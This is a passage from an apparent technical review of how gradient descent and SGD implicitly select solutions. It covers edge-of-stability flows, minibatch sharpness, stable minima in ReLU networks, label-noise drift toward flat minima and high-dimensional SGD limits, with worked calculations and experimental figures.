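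Edge Flow does not time that oscillation correctly, because the timing is sensitive to the numerical step and to the minimum swing that the simulation imposes. Once several eigenvalues have reached the threshold, the sharpness under gradient descent settles somewhat above 2/η, and Edge Flow reproduces only part of the excess. Marion suspects that neither error matters much for the solution reached. This is plausible given how close the paths are, but the comparison covers only small full-batch runs.

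A third model, *rod flow*, treats two successive positions of gradient descent as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and extent. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive it and the central flow from the same function of two positions:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The gradient of A is zero exactly at the fixed points of gradient descent and at the pairs of points between which it alternates. On the quadratic loss with w′ = −w, A equals (s − 2/η)w², which changes sign at the stability threshold s = 2/η.

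The derivation also explains how rod flow and the central flow differ. Training at the edge has three time scales. The swings change sign on the fast one, their size rises and falls on the intermediate one, and the center drifts on the slow one. Rod flow averages over only the fast scale, while the central flow averages over the fast and intermediate scales, so the central flow is a time-averaged rod flow. Marion had objected that the original rod flow missed the self-stabilization at the onset. Regis and Chewi correct an error in the original and report that the new version follows gradient descent through the transition. They also derive both flows for momentum methods, including Adam.

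### Minibatches settle at a lower sharpness

Under minibatch SGD, the sharpness of the full training loss levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead. They left open why the full-batch sharpness stays lower.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) measured sharpness in networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, for which the stability threshold 2/η is 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50.

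Their explanation, from April 2026, balances two quantities. Let α be the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and let β be the squared length of ∇S, leaving out its component along u. The sharpness stays level on average only if the mean of x² is 2α/β, as in the central flow. Now let y be the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. Each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy) and adds noise of variance η²v, where v is the variance of the batch gradient along u. Because the noise keeps adding to x², the mean can stay at 2α/β only if the multiplication shrinks x, which requires a negative y. Solving for y, and dropping the small term in y², gives a gap of

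ηβv/(4α)

In short, noise supplies part of the swings that hold the sharpness down, so the balance is reached at a lower sharpness.

Since v is inversely proportional to the batch size b, the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues fitted a power law and found a gap proportional to b^(−1.27) instead of b^(−1). Reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 50 should multiply the gap by 20, but in the fully connected network it rose from 0.4 to 17, a factor of about 40. The predicted size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures α, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction and rough scaling of the effect than for the formula.

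In November 2026 Schmid and Murray offered another explanation, that the curvature itself varies between batches. If a batch has curvature h along u, a step multiplies x by 1 − ηh, and the mean of (1 − ηh)² is (1 − ηS)² plus η² times the variance of h. The extra variance makes training unstable sooner. If the variance of h is κS²/b, the threshold falls to about

2 / [η(1 + κ/b)]

With η = 0.01 and κ/b = 0.1, for example, it falls from 200 to about 182. This effect and the one Liao and colleagues describe could both be present. Schmid and Murray consider the earlier account incomplete because batch noise also spreads the parameters in directions other than the sharpest one, and that spread affects the sharpness too. Their formula marks the point where the average of x² diverges, but typical runs can remain bounded beyond it. Their tests used networks with at most a few thousand parameters,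 and how much each mechanism contributes in a large network is unknown. Both concern the level at which sharpness settles, which is separate from the drift that label noise causes among equally good minima.

### A solution that finite steps rule out

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in one setting, the different path must also lead to a substantially different function. The setting is a two-layer ReLU network with a single input x, trained on n noisy labels with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. The learned function f consists of straight segments joined end to end, and its complexity lies in the kinks between them.

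The argument begins with stability. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η. When the network interpolates, the Hessian is the average over the training examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Mulayoff and others had shown in 2021 that the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx. Any interpolating solution that gradient descent can settle at must therefore satisfy

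∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The integral sums the changes in slope at the kinks, each weighted by a function g(x) that depends on the training inputs. The weight is largest near the middle of the data and falls toward zero at the ends, because a kink near an end affects the output on few examples.

Suppose that the inputs are evenly spaced, the true function is zero, and the labels are noise with standard deviation σ. Neighboring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so a function through every label has slopes of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at each of the n points, so the integral is of order σn². It can stay below 1/η only if η is of order 1/(σn²) or smaller. With ten times as many examples, the step size would have to be a hundred times smaller, and adding neurons doesn't help. This limit doesn't apply to gradient flow on the same empirical loss,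 which may therefore fit every wrong label.

The theorem is asymptotic in form, and its bound also gives no information in practice when n is too small. The lower bound on the integral is proportional to n − 24 log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, so for 95% confidence n must exceed about 72.

The main experiment trains a network with 100 hidden neurons on 30 points from a tent function with its peak at the center, plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. With step size η = 0.4, gradient descent settled on a smooth function with few kinks. With η = 0.01, it found a much more complex function that had begun to fit the noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because steps that are too large also rule out the true function.

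A rough calculation shows why these two step sizes behave differently. The limit on the weighted integral, 1/η − ½, is 2 at η = 0.4 and 99.5 at η = 0.01. The integral is about 0.27 for the tent. It would typically be about 14 for straight lines joining the 30 noisy points, which is about the least bending that passes through all of them. The limit therefore rules out this fit at η = 0.4 but not at η = 0.01.

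Qiao and colleagues also prove that, away from the ends of the data, the squared error of the learned function falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for functions of this kind. To prove it, they have to assume that gradient descent reaches a training loss below the noise level. It did so in their experiments, but they have no proof that it always will.

Here finite steps improve on the idealized run. This doesn't refute the Discretization Hypothesis as Simon and colleagues state it, because another method can provide the same benefit. Qiao and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also limits the total change of slope.

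### The protection weakens with many inputs

In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to d-dimensional inputs spread uniformly over a ball. For solutions at which gradient descent can settle, the gap between training and test error still goes to zero as n grows, but the guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also prove that no guarantee covering all such solutions can give a rate faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks trained with weight decay, the comparable rate is n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

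With d = 10, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data even at the better of the two rates for stable solutions, compared with 16 times as much with weight decay. The difference grows quickly with d.

The weakness comes from the edges of the data. A ReLU neuron in d dimensions switches on along a flat boundary. If that boundary lies a fraction t of the way from the center of the ball to its surface, the weight g is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway out, g is 1/8 of its central value for d = 1 but 1/4,096 for d = 10. A neuron whose boundary is near the surface can therefore have very large weights of its own while hardly affecting the sharpness, because it is active on few examples. The number of separate directions in which to place such neurons also grows exponentially with dimension. As a result, the network fits the data in small pieces, each with its own neurons, which Liang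 and colleagues call *neural shattering*.

In one experiment, a network with 2,048 neurons was trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With step size η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2, as the theory requires, but each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, compared with 0.055 for η = 0.01 with weight decay. The paper labels these figures as training errors, but its conclusion that the network trained with η = 0.9 overfits makes sense only if the figures measure the distance from the true function.

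That comparison changes both the step size and the weight decay, so it cannot isolate the effect of the large step, but it does show that a large step is a poor substitute for weight decay here. In a second set of runs, with one to five inputs, Liang and colleagues measured how quickly the error fell as the dataset size n grew. At five inputs without weight decay, the error fell roughly like n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay, it fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times as much data would be enough to halve it.

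These results assume a two-layer network and inputs spread evenly over a ball. Real images and text are far from evenly spread, and Liang and colleagues leave open how the structure of such data would change the weight g and therefore the strength of the protection.

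## How fresh label noise selects among solutions that fit equally well

The stability threshold 2/η rises as the step size η shrinks, so with small steps it rules out few solutions. Label noise can still select among the remaining ones, but this takes many steps.

### The two-parameter model with noisy labels

In the earlier example, the model's output is the product of two parameters, now called u and v, with target 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)². Gradient flow preserves the imbalance u² − v², so from a start at (3, 0.1), where the imbalance is 8.99, it ends at about (3.02, 0.33).

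With fresh label noise of variance σ², each step uses the label 1 + ε, so the residual is r = uv − 1 − ε. As before, an SGD step multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²r², because the terms proportional to η cancel. Positive and negative errors both shrink the imbalance, so their effects accumulate. Once uv is close to 1, r² averages about σ², so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step and the parameters drift toward (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps.

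| Steps after fitting | u² − v² | (u, v) | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.99 | (3.02, 0.33) | 9.21 |
| 6,900 | 4.50 | (2.17, 0.46) | 4.92 |
| 13,900 | 2.25 | (1.62, 0.62) | 3.01 |
| 20,800 | 1.12 | (1.31, 0.76) | 2.29 |
| 27,700 | 0.56 | (1.15, 0.87) | 2.08 |

The last column is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. At uv = 1 this Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the trace equals the sharpness. The drift lowers the trace from 9.2 to 2, the smallest value possible when uv = 1.

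Fitting the target is much faster. From (3, 0.1), the average error falls from 0.7 to 0.01 in about 45 steps. Gradient descent with exact gradients and the same step size removes only about 0.03% of the imbalance over its whole run, because r goes to zero before the imbalance can shrink much.

In terms of training time t, which is η times the number of steps, the imbalance decays like e^(−ησ²t). For any fixed t, this decay disappears as η goes to zero, so theorems that compare SGD with gradient flow over a fixed training time are correct but don't capture the drift. If the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η², the drift remains however small η is. Halving the step size means the same drift takes four times as many steps.

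### The same drift in a network

In a network that fits every label, the gradient on example i is its residual times ∇fᵢ, the gradient of the output on that example. Label noise therefore moves the parameters in directions that change the outputs, which takes them off the set of zero-loss solutions. Gradient descent on the loss then moves them back toward it. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue h, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ²h. The variance of the displacement settles at ησ²/(2 − ηh), which is about ησ²/2 for small steps, regardless of h.

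As in the central flow, a displacement x along this eigenvector adds ½x²∇h to the gradient, but here the noise supplies x² instead of the swings at the edge of stability. Averaging over the noise and summing over the eigenvectors gives a velocity of

−(ησ²/4) ∇tr(H)

of which only the part along the zero-loss set matters, because the loss cancels the rest. For the two-parameter model, this formula gives the same decay rate as the exact calculation. With batches of B examples, σ²/B replaces σ², so the drift is B times slower.

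Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved the first general theorem of this kind, for squared loss and networks whose output is smooth in the parameters. A solution with zero training error attracts label-noise SGD only if, compared with nearby solutions that also have zero error, it minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(θ)‖²

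At zero loss, this is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Blanc and colleagues say the strength of the effect is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, but in the calculation above and in later theorems it is proportional to the variance. Their proof also covers only about η^(−1.6) training steps, during which the parameters move a distance of about η^0.4, which shrinks to zero as η does.

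Two papers from 2021 extended the analysis to longer runs. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, chain many local analyses together. They prove that if label-noise SGD starts near a zero-loss solution, it comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where L is the training loss and

λ = ησ²/B,  R(θ) = −(1/2η) tr log(I − ½ηH)

An eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + … to R. When the step size η is small, only the first term matters, and R is about a quarter of the Hessian's trace. At ηh = 1.9, the full contribution is about three times the first term, and it goes to infinity as ηh approaches 2. Large steps therefore penalize the largest eigenvalues most. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), which is ten at the common setting β = 0.9.

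Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, instead let η go to zero while the number of steps grows like 1/η². They track the point that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters. In the two-parameter model, this means tracking u² − v² and ignoring the rapid fluctuations of uv. They prove that in this limit SGD first jumps to the zero-loss set and then moves along it. For label noise, the motion along the set is the deterministic flow derived above.

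Their theorem also covers other kinds of noise, which can lead to other solutions. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the parameters also wander at random along the zero-loss set, and the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues instead of their sum. A theorem about SGD with generic Gaussian noise may therefore predict the wrong solution for training with noisy labels. The proof also assumes that the zero-loss set is smooth, with the same number of nonzero eigenvalues at every point.

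### When the drift changes what the network predicts

In the two-parameter model, the drift changes the parameters but not the output, which stays near 1. In general, drift can change the output only if the zero-loss set contains different functions and some of them can be reached at flatter minima than others. With unlimited data and noise that averages to zero, all minimizers of the squared loss agree on inputs like those in training, so the drift can affect only the parameters and the outputs on unfamiliar inputs. With a finite dataset, it can also affect test error.

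Li and colleagues prove such a benefit for sparse regression, where the label is a weighted sum of d inputs and only κ of the weights are nonzero. The model represents each weight as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². If the inputs are random values of 1 and −1, the trace of the Hessian at zero loss is 4Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For a given wⱼ, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, reached when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero. The flattest solution is therefore the one with the smallest Σ|wⱼ|, a standard criterion for finding sparse solutions.

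As a result, label-noise SGD recovers the true weights from on the order of κ ln d examples, from almost any starting point. This requires a small enough η and on the order of 1/η² steps. Gradient descent from very large initial weights needs on the order of d examples. In this setting, called the *kernel regime*, the parameters barely change relative to their size, and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression. With n examples, its expected squared error is at least (1 − n/d) times the error of predicting zero everywhere.

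With d = 10,000 and κ = 10, for instance, κ ln d is about 92, while gradient descent in the kernel regime still has at least 90% of the original error when trained on 1,000 examples. This comparison depends on the starting point, because gradient descent from small initial weights also tends to find sparse solutions in this model. Label noise mainly removes that dependence.

Experiments on recovering a hidden matrix show the same pattern. Blanc and colleagues generated a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 and took 2,500 measurements of it, each a random weighted sum of its entries. The model was UUᵀ, where U is a 100 × 100 matrix that started as the identity. Training error quickly approached zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η², as the theory predicts.

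Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, repeated the comparison with products of 2, 3, 5 and 10 matrices. The hidden 60 × 60 matrix had rank 3, and they used 600 measurements, far fewer than its 3,600 entries. Under label noise, the trace of the Hessian fell, and the sum of the product's singular values approached the smallest value consistent with the data. Test loss also fell sharply, ending much lower than under minibatch SGD without label noise. For comparison, choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries would leave an expected 5/6 of the original error.

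Gatmiry and colleagues also explain why flatness helps here. With enough random measurements, the smallest trace among a matrix's factorizations is nearly proportional to a power of the sum of the matrix's singular values. The flattest solution therefore has nearly the smallest sum, which favors low rank.

### When flat solutions are no better

The link between flatness and low rank can fail when the measurements are different. Gatmiry and colleagues solve the case of a single measurement exactly. If that measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries and the product has L layers, the smallest trace for a symmetric matrix with singular values σᵢ is

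L Σ σᵢ^(2−2/L)

Suppose the measured sum is positive. With two layers the exponent is 1, and every matrix with that sum and no negative eigenvalues is equally flat. With three or more layers the exponent exceeds 1, so spreading the sum over many singular values lowers the trace. The flattest solution is then a multiple of the identity matrix, which has full rank. For a 60 × 60 matrix and three layers, its trace is about a quarter of that of a rank-one solution. The example shows that favoring flat solutions doesn't always favor low rank, although no method could identify a hidden matrix from one measurement.

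Dinh and others argued in 2017 that sharp solutions can also predict well, because rescaling the layers can make some networks arbitrarily sharp without changing their outputs. So a trained network's sharpness is weak evidence of how well it predicts, unless something else fixes the relative scales of its layers.

Blanc and colleagues found no drift in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer. The size of ∇fᵢ in these networks depends only on which units are active and on fixed weights, so small parameter changes cannot reduce it. When both layers were trainable, label noise did affect the solution. On 12 points with a single input, training without label noise produced curves that varied with the random initialization, while training with it from ten different initializations produced similar curves that bent little more than needed to fit the points.

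*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that label-noise SGD with a small enough step size reaches the flattest zero-loss solution from any start in certain two-layer networks. These networks have smooth activation functions, such as x³ + x, and fixed output weights. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. The number of steps is proportional to 1/(η²σ²), as in the two-parameter model. In the flattest solution, all the neurons respond identically to each training example. This is a strong form of simplicity, but the theorem doesn't show that it improves predictions on new examples.

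### Minibatch noise can run out

Ordinary minibatch noise comes from differences between examples. If a network fits every example exactly, every residual is zero, so the gradient on every batch is zero too. Minibatch SGD then stops moving, even if the solution generalizes badly. Fresh label noise keeps the parameters moving even after the network has fit every example.

The selection effect requires that the residuals cannot all vanish. Blanc and colleagues point out that adding a fresh error of +δ or −δ to each label is equivalent to training on two permanent copies of each example, with labels y + δ and y − δ, which no model can fit at once. In the two-parameter model, a dataset with just the labels 0 and 2 gives a residual of 1 or −1 whenever uv = 1, so the imbalance decays as it does under fresh noise with σ = 1. A large network can, however, fit fixed wrong labels on distinct inputs,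 and the noise then stops.

Damian and colleagues tested whether training could escape bad solutions, using a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10. They prepared two networks that classified every training image correctly but did badly on new ones. The first was trained with full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second was trained to fit random labels before being trained on the correct ones, and had 48%. They then continued training both with minibatches, replacing labels at random with probability 0.2. The first network became as accurate as one trained with ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of that accuracy. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose.

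This experiment doesn't isolate the drift, however. With squared loss, label errors that average to zero leave the average gradient unchanged. With the cross-entropy loss used here, random label changes penalize confident predictions. In a two-class problem with a 20% chance of a flip, the average loss is lowest when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 80%, not 100%. The prepared networks were probably much more confident than the level that minimizes the new loss, so the average gradient alone would have moved them.

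Minibatch noise that eventually vanishes can still affect the solution. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies regression with weights βⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ², where every aⱼ and bⱼ starts at α. Each input has its own copy of the earlier two-parameter model, with u = a + b and v = a − b, so uv = β and u² − v² = 4ab. Gradient flow keeps each product ab at α². An SGD step multiplies that product by 1 − η²r²x², where x is the value of that input and r is the residual.

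Gradient flow in this model ends at the zero-loss solution that minimizes a known function of the weights. For small α this function behaves like Σ|βⱼ|, which favors sparse solutions, and for large α like Σβⱼ², which does not. Using a continuous-time model of SGD, Pesme and colleagues prove that with high probability SGD ends at the solution for a smaller starting value,

α∞ = α exp(−2ηc ∫₀^∞ L dt)

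where c is the mean square of the input in question, so α∞ can differ between inputs. The more slowly the loss falls, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution. But the integral is finite, because the noise dies out as training converges. Its size has a bound that doesn't depend on η, so for a fixed α the effect disappears as the step size goes to zero. Label noise that never stops would make the integral grow without limit.

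In their main experiment, Pesme and colleagues used 40 examples with 100 inputs each, of which 5 mattered. SGD found a solution with lower test error than gradient descent from the same start. When they computed α∞ from the SGD run and started gradient descent at that value, it converged to nearly the same solution as SGD. In the kernel regime, where α is very large, they observed no benefit from the noise but did not prove that there is none.

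Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) appear to reach a different conclusion in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. They analyze one-pass SGD in linear networks whose layers are full matrices, and track the strength of each of the target matrix's singular directions in the product of the layers. As under gradient flow, the network learns the target's strongest directions first, and noise mainly changes how long each one takes. Each strength ends at its gradient-flow value if there is no label noise. Adding label noise makes it fluctuate around a value very close to that one, with a variance proportional to ησ²/B.

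These findings are compatible with the drift. For two layers, a target of 1, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, Corlouer and colleagues' formula gives a variance of 0.01, and a direct calculation for the product uv near (1, 1) gives the same. But their equations assume balanced layers, which in the two-parameter model means u² = v², so there is no imbalance for noise to remove. Corlouer and colleagues also train on unlimited data, for which only one product of the layers minimizes the loss. In their simulations, the pattern roughly holds without exact balance, but the strength of the product doesn't show how that strength is divided between the layers.

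Label noise acts like a fixed penalty R throughout training, but with more general minibatch noise, the function that SGD reduces can change as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, which would be impossible if it were steadily lowering any single function.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

If noise often acts like a penalty, training with an explicit penalty instead of noise should do about as well. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). Their full-batch runs computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images.

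| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with clipped gradients | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a larger step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping, which shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, kept training stable near the edge of stability. Together, longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor optimization, not the missing noise. This is unsurprising, since SGD makes 390 updates per pass through the data and full-batch training makes one.

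The penalty closed the rest. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into fixed blocks and added

(η/4) × the average of ‖g_b‖²

to the loss, where g_b is the gradient on block b. This is the small-step correction for gradient descent from the previous section, with block gradients in place of the full gradient. Other researchers had derived it as an approximation to the average effect of minibatch SGD. Adding the same penalty to SGD itself made little difference, with 95.81% against 95.70%, as one would expect if SGD already had most of its benefit.

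The formula also reconciles this experiment with the label-noise theorems by showing that an explicit penalty can replace the noise. For a block of one example and squared loss, ‖g_b‖² is r²‖∇f‖², which vanishes when the network fits the example. Fresh label noise changes its average to (r² + σ²)‖∇f‖², where r is now the residual without the noise. At a perfect fit, this leaves a penalty of (ησ²/4)‖∇f‖², whose average over the examples is ησ²/4 times the trace of the Hessian. This is the small-step form of the penalty that Damian and colleagues derived.

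The runs in the table still had some randomness because the training images were randomly cropped and flipped. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made a fixed dataset with ten altered versions of each image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same images. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD reached 90.07% after they had retuned it.

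Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradients did not reproduce the benefit. With the same 300 updates as the plain full-batch run, one kind of noise lowered accuracy to 61.41% and another raised it only to 79.25%. Minibatch noise is unnecessary for high accuracy on this task, but it saves computation, because the full-batch runs needed ten times as many passes through the data and extra computation for the penalty. The experiment compared accuracy on one kind of image, so it does not show whether the two methods produce networks that behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

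## Why sampling noise does not average out in high dimension

The label-noise drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, much longer than fitting the data takes. In a model with many parameters, sampling noise can change the result within the time gradient flow takes to fit the data. The noise averages to zero in every direction, but its squared length does not. With thousands of directions, the squares can add up to an effect as large as the gradient's.

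### Linear regression with fresh data

Suppose that each input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries and that its label is w*·x plus noise of variance σ². One-pass SGD with a batch of one and loss ½(w·x − y)² follows the rule

w ← w − η(w·x − y)x

Let v be the expected value of ‖w − w*‖², which is twice the excess population loss. One step changes it to

[1 − 2η + η²(d + 2)]v + η²σ²d

The −2η term is the progress the exact gradient would make. The η² terms come from the squared length of the update. The exact gradient, w − w*, has squared length v, but the sampled gradient's squared length averages about d(v + σ²), because the squared length of x is about d times that of a single entry. Nearly all of each update is therefore perpendicular to the useful direction, and by Pythagoras a perpendicular move increases the distance to w*.

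The error stops changing at

v = ησ²d / [2 − η(d + 2)]

For a fixed d, the error settles at a value that goes to zero with η, as in the classical theory. If η = c/d, the dimension cancels, and for large d the error settles at cσ²/(2 − c) instead of the zero that population gradient flow predicts.

| c | η for d = 1,000 | Where v settles (large d) | Examples needed to halve the distance to that value |
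|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05σ² | 3.6d |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.33σ² | 0.9d |
| 1 | 0.001 | σ² | 0.7d |
| 1.9 | 0.0019 | 19σ² | 3.6d |
| 2 or more | 0.002 or more | nowhere, v grows without limit | – |

Smaller steps lower the error floor but require more data. At c = 0.02 the floor is about 0.01σ², and halving the gap between the error and the floor takes 17.5d examples. Shrinking the steps during training also helps, but no method can estimate d weights exactly from only a few times d noisy examples.

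In terms of training time t, the error for large d follows

dv/dt = −2v + c(v + σ²)

Gradient flow has only the first term. When d is large, individual runs hardly differ from this curve, so the noise acts as a second, predictable force. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023), which derives such equations for a wider class of models, points out that without the factor 1/d in the step size, SGD would become either pure noise or gradient flow as the dimension grows.

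The number of inputs overstates the problem when a few directions dominate the data. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) gives an elementary derivation of a stability condition long known in signal processing. If T is the sum of the input variances and h is the largest one, the largest stable step size lies between 2/(T + 2h) and 2/T. With exact gradients, the limit is 2/h. The ratio T/h, called the *effective rank*, therefore replaces the dimension. For 1,000 inputs of variance 1, the limit is about 0.002. If the variances are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is about 0.25. If they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it is about 0.61, and adding more inputs hardly changes it, although the weights of the weakest inputs take longer to learn.

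Larger batches allow larger steps. With equal variances and batches of B examples, the step-size limit is 2B/(d + B + 1), which grows in proportion to B until B is comparable to d. But Valeyre finds that larger batches don't reduce the number of examples needed to learn.

### The critical step size

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, extend this kind of calculation to other models. They follow a few *summary statistics*, such as the squared length of the parameter vector or its overlap with a hidden direction, instead of every parameter. If V is the covariance matrix of the sampled gradient, one step changes a statistic u on average by about

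−η⟨∇L, ∇u⟩ + ½η² tr(V∇²u)

The first term is population gradient flow. The second, divided by η, is called the *population corrector*. An overlap is linear in the parameters, so its second derivatives are zero and it has no corrector of its own. For a squared length, ∇²u is twice the identity matrix, so the corrector is η times the sum of all the variances in V. If each variance is of order one, the sum is of order d, and the corrector matters once η is of order 1/d.

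For one-pass SGD, the chosen statistics provably follow population gradient flow as the dimension d grows, provided the step size is below the critical scale. At the critical scale, the correction from sampling noise remains. This result requires that the current values of the statistics be enough to determine how they evolve, without further information about the parameters.

One of their examples shows how the corrector moves a fixed point. Each observation is a matrix λssᵀ plus independent standard Gaussian noise in every entry, and training fits it with xxᵀ to find the unit vector s. Let m be the overlap x·s, and let q be the squared length of the rest of x. With step size c/d and squared-error loss,

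dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − q)

dq/dt = −8(m² + q)(q − c)

Population gradient flow is the case c = 0, where q goes to zero and m² goes to λ, so training finds s however weak the signal is, unless m starts at exactly zero. When c is positive, noise holds q at c. If λ exceeds c, m² settles at λ − c; otherwise m goes to zero. With c = 1 and λ = 1.2, the cosine of the angle between x and s ends at about 0.41 instead of 1. With c = 1 and λ = 0.8, the final x contains no information about s.

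Noise can also create a barrier in the starting overlap m. If the observations are three-dimensional arrays, with c = 1, λ = 4 and q = 1, the equations have an unstable fixed point at m ≈ 0.30. A run that starts above this point moves toward m = 1, while one that starts below it loses its overlap. The barrier moves toward zero as c shrinks, so gradient flow has no such barrier.

### When a fixed point repels or attracts

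In *phase retrieval*, the label is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction, plus noise. In d dimensions, a random starting point has an overlap of only about 1/√d with that direction, so training can succeed quickly only if the point of zero overlap repels the parameters. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) shows that, at the critical scale, whether it repels them depends on both the step size and the label noise.

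Whether zero overlap attracts or repels depends on u, the squared length of the part of the parameter vector perpendicular to the hidden direction. Zero overlap repels if u settles below 1 and attracts if u settles above 1. Population gradient flow holds u at 1/3, and sampling noise raises it. Without label noise, u settles at about 0.44 for c = 0.05 and 0.73 for c = 0.09, and it grows without limit above c ≈ 0.0901. So without label noise, zero overlap repels at every step size for which u settles.

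Zero overlap attracts only if the label noise has a variance above 4, twice the variance of the noiseless labels. With a noise variance of 10 and c = 0.04, u settles at about 0.82 and the overlap can grow. With c = 0.047, u settles at about 1.12 and the overlap keeps returning toward zero. When c exceeds about 0.0475, u diverges. Zero overlap therefore attracts only in a narrow range of step sizes just below the largest usable one. For targets with an *information exponent* of three or more, whose low-order terms contain no information about the hidden direction, Rangriz proves that zero overlap always attracts when u starts at a fixed point.

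### Two-layer networks

Sampling noise can also keep the loss of a two-layer network above zero. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) describes cases in which population gradient flow would learn the target perfectly, but one-pass SGD in high dimension levels off at a positive loss. Smaller steps reduce this remaining loss, which is consistent with the step-size condition in Mei and colleagues' bound.

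Not every bad end state in these models comes from noise, though. Ben Arous and colleagues train a network with two ReLU units to separate two clusters of points, centered at μ and −μ. Its output is the sigmoid of

a₁·ReLU(W₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(W₂·x)

and training uses the logistic loss with weight decay of strength α. Seven statistics describe the run: the two output weights, the overlaps of W₁ and W₂ with μ, and three inner products between the remaining parts of W₁ and W₂.

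At a random start, both overlaps are close to zero, and each then takes the sign of its unit's output weight. A unit responds to the cluster at μ if its overlap is positive and to the cluster at −μ if its overlap is negative. If the output weights have opposite signs, each unit covers one cluster and the network becomes an optimal classifier. With probability ½ they have the same sign, and both units respond to the same cluster. At α = 0.1, the network then eventually gives the correct label a probability of 80% on that cluster and 50% at every point in the other. Ben Arous and colleagues describe this as misclassifying half of the data. This end state is unstable in principle, but escaping it takes much longer than reaching it. About half of 500 simulated runs in 500 dimensions ended in this state.

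These exact results hold in the limit of very tight clusters, where the corrector vanishes because it is proportional to the variance within a cluster. Population gradient flow from the same starting point would therefore fail the same way. Random initialization causes the failure, and extra units make it rarer. In a harder version with four clusters, four units succeed only if each covers a different cluster, so they fail with probability 29/32. By the paper's formula, ten units succeed about 78% of the time and twenty units about 99%.

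### Many passes over a limited dataset

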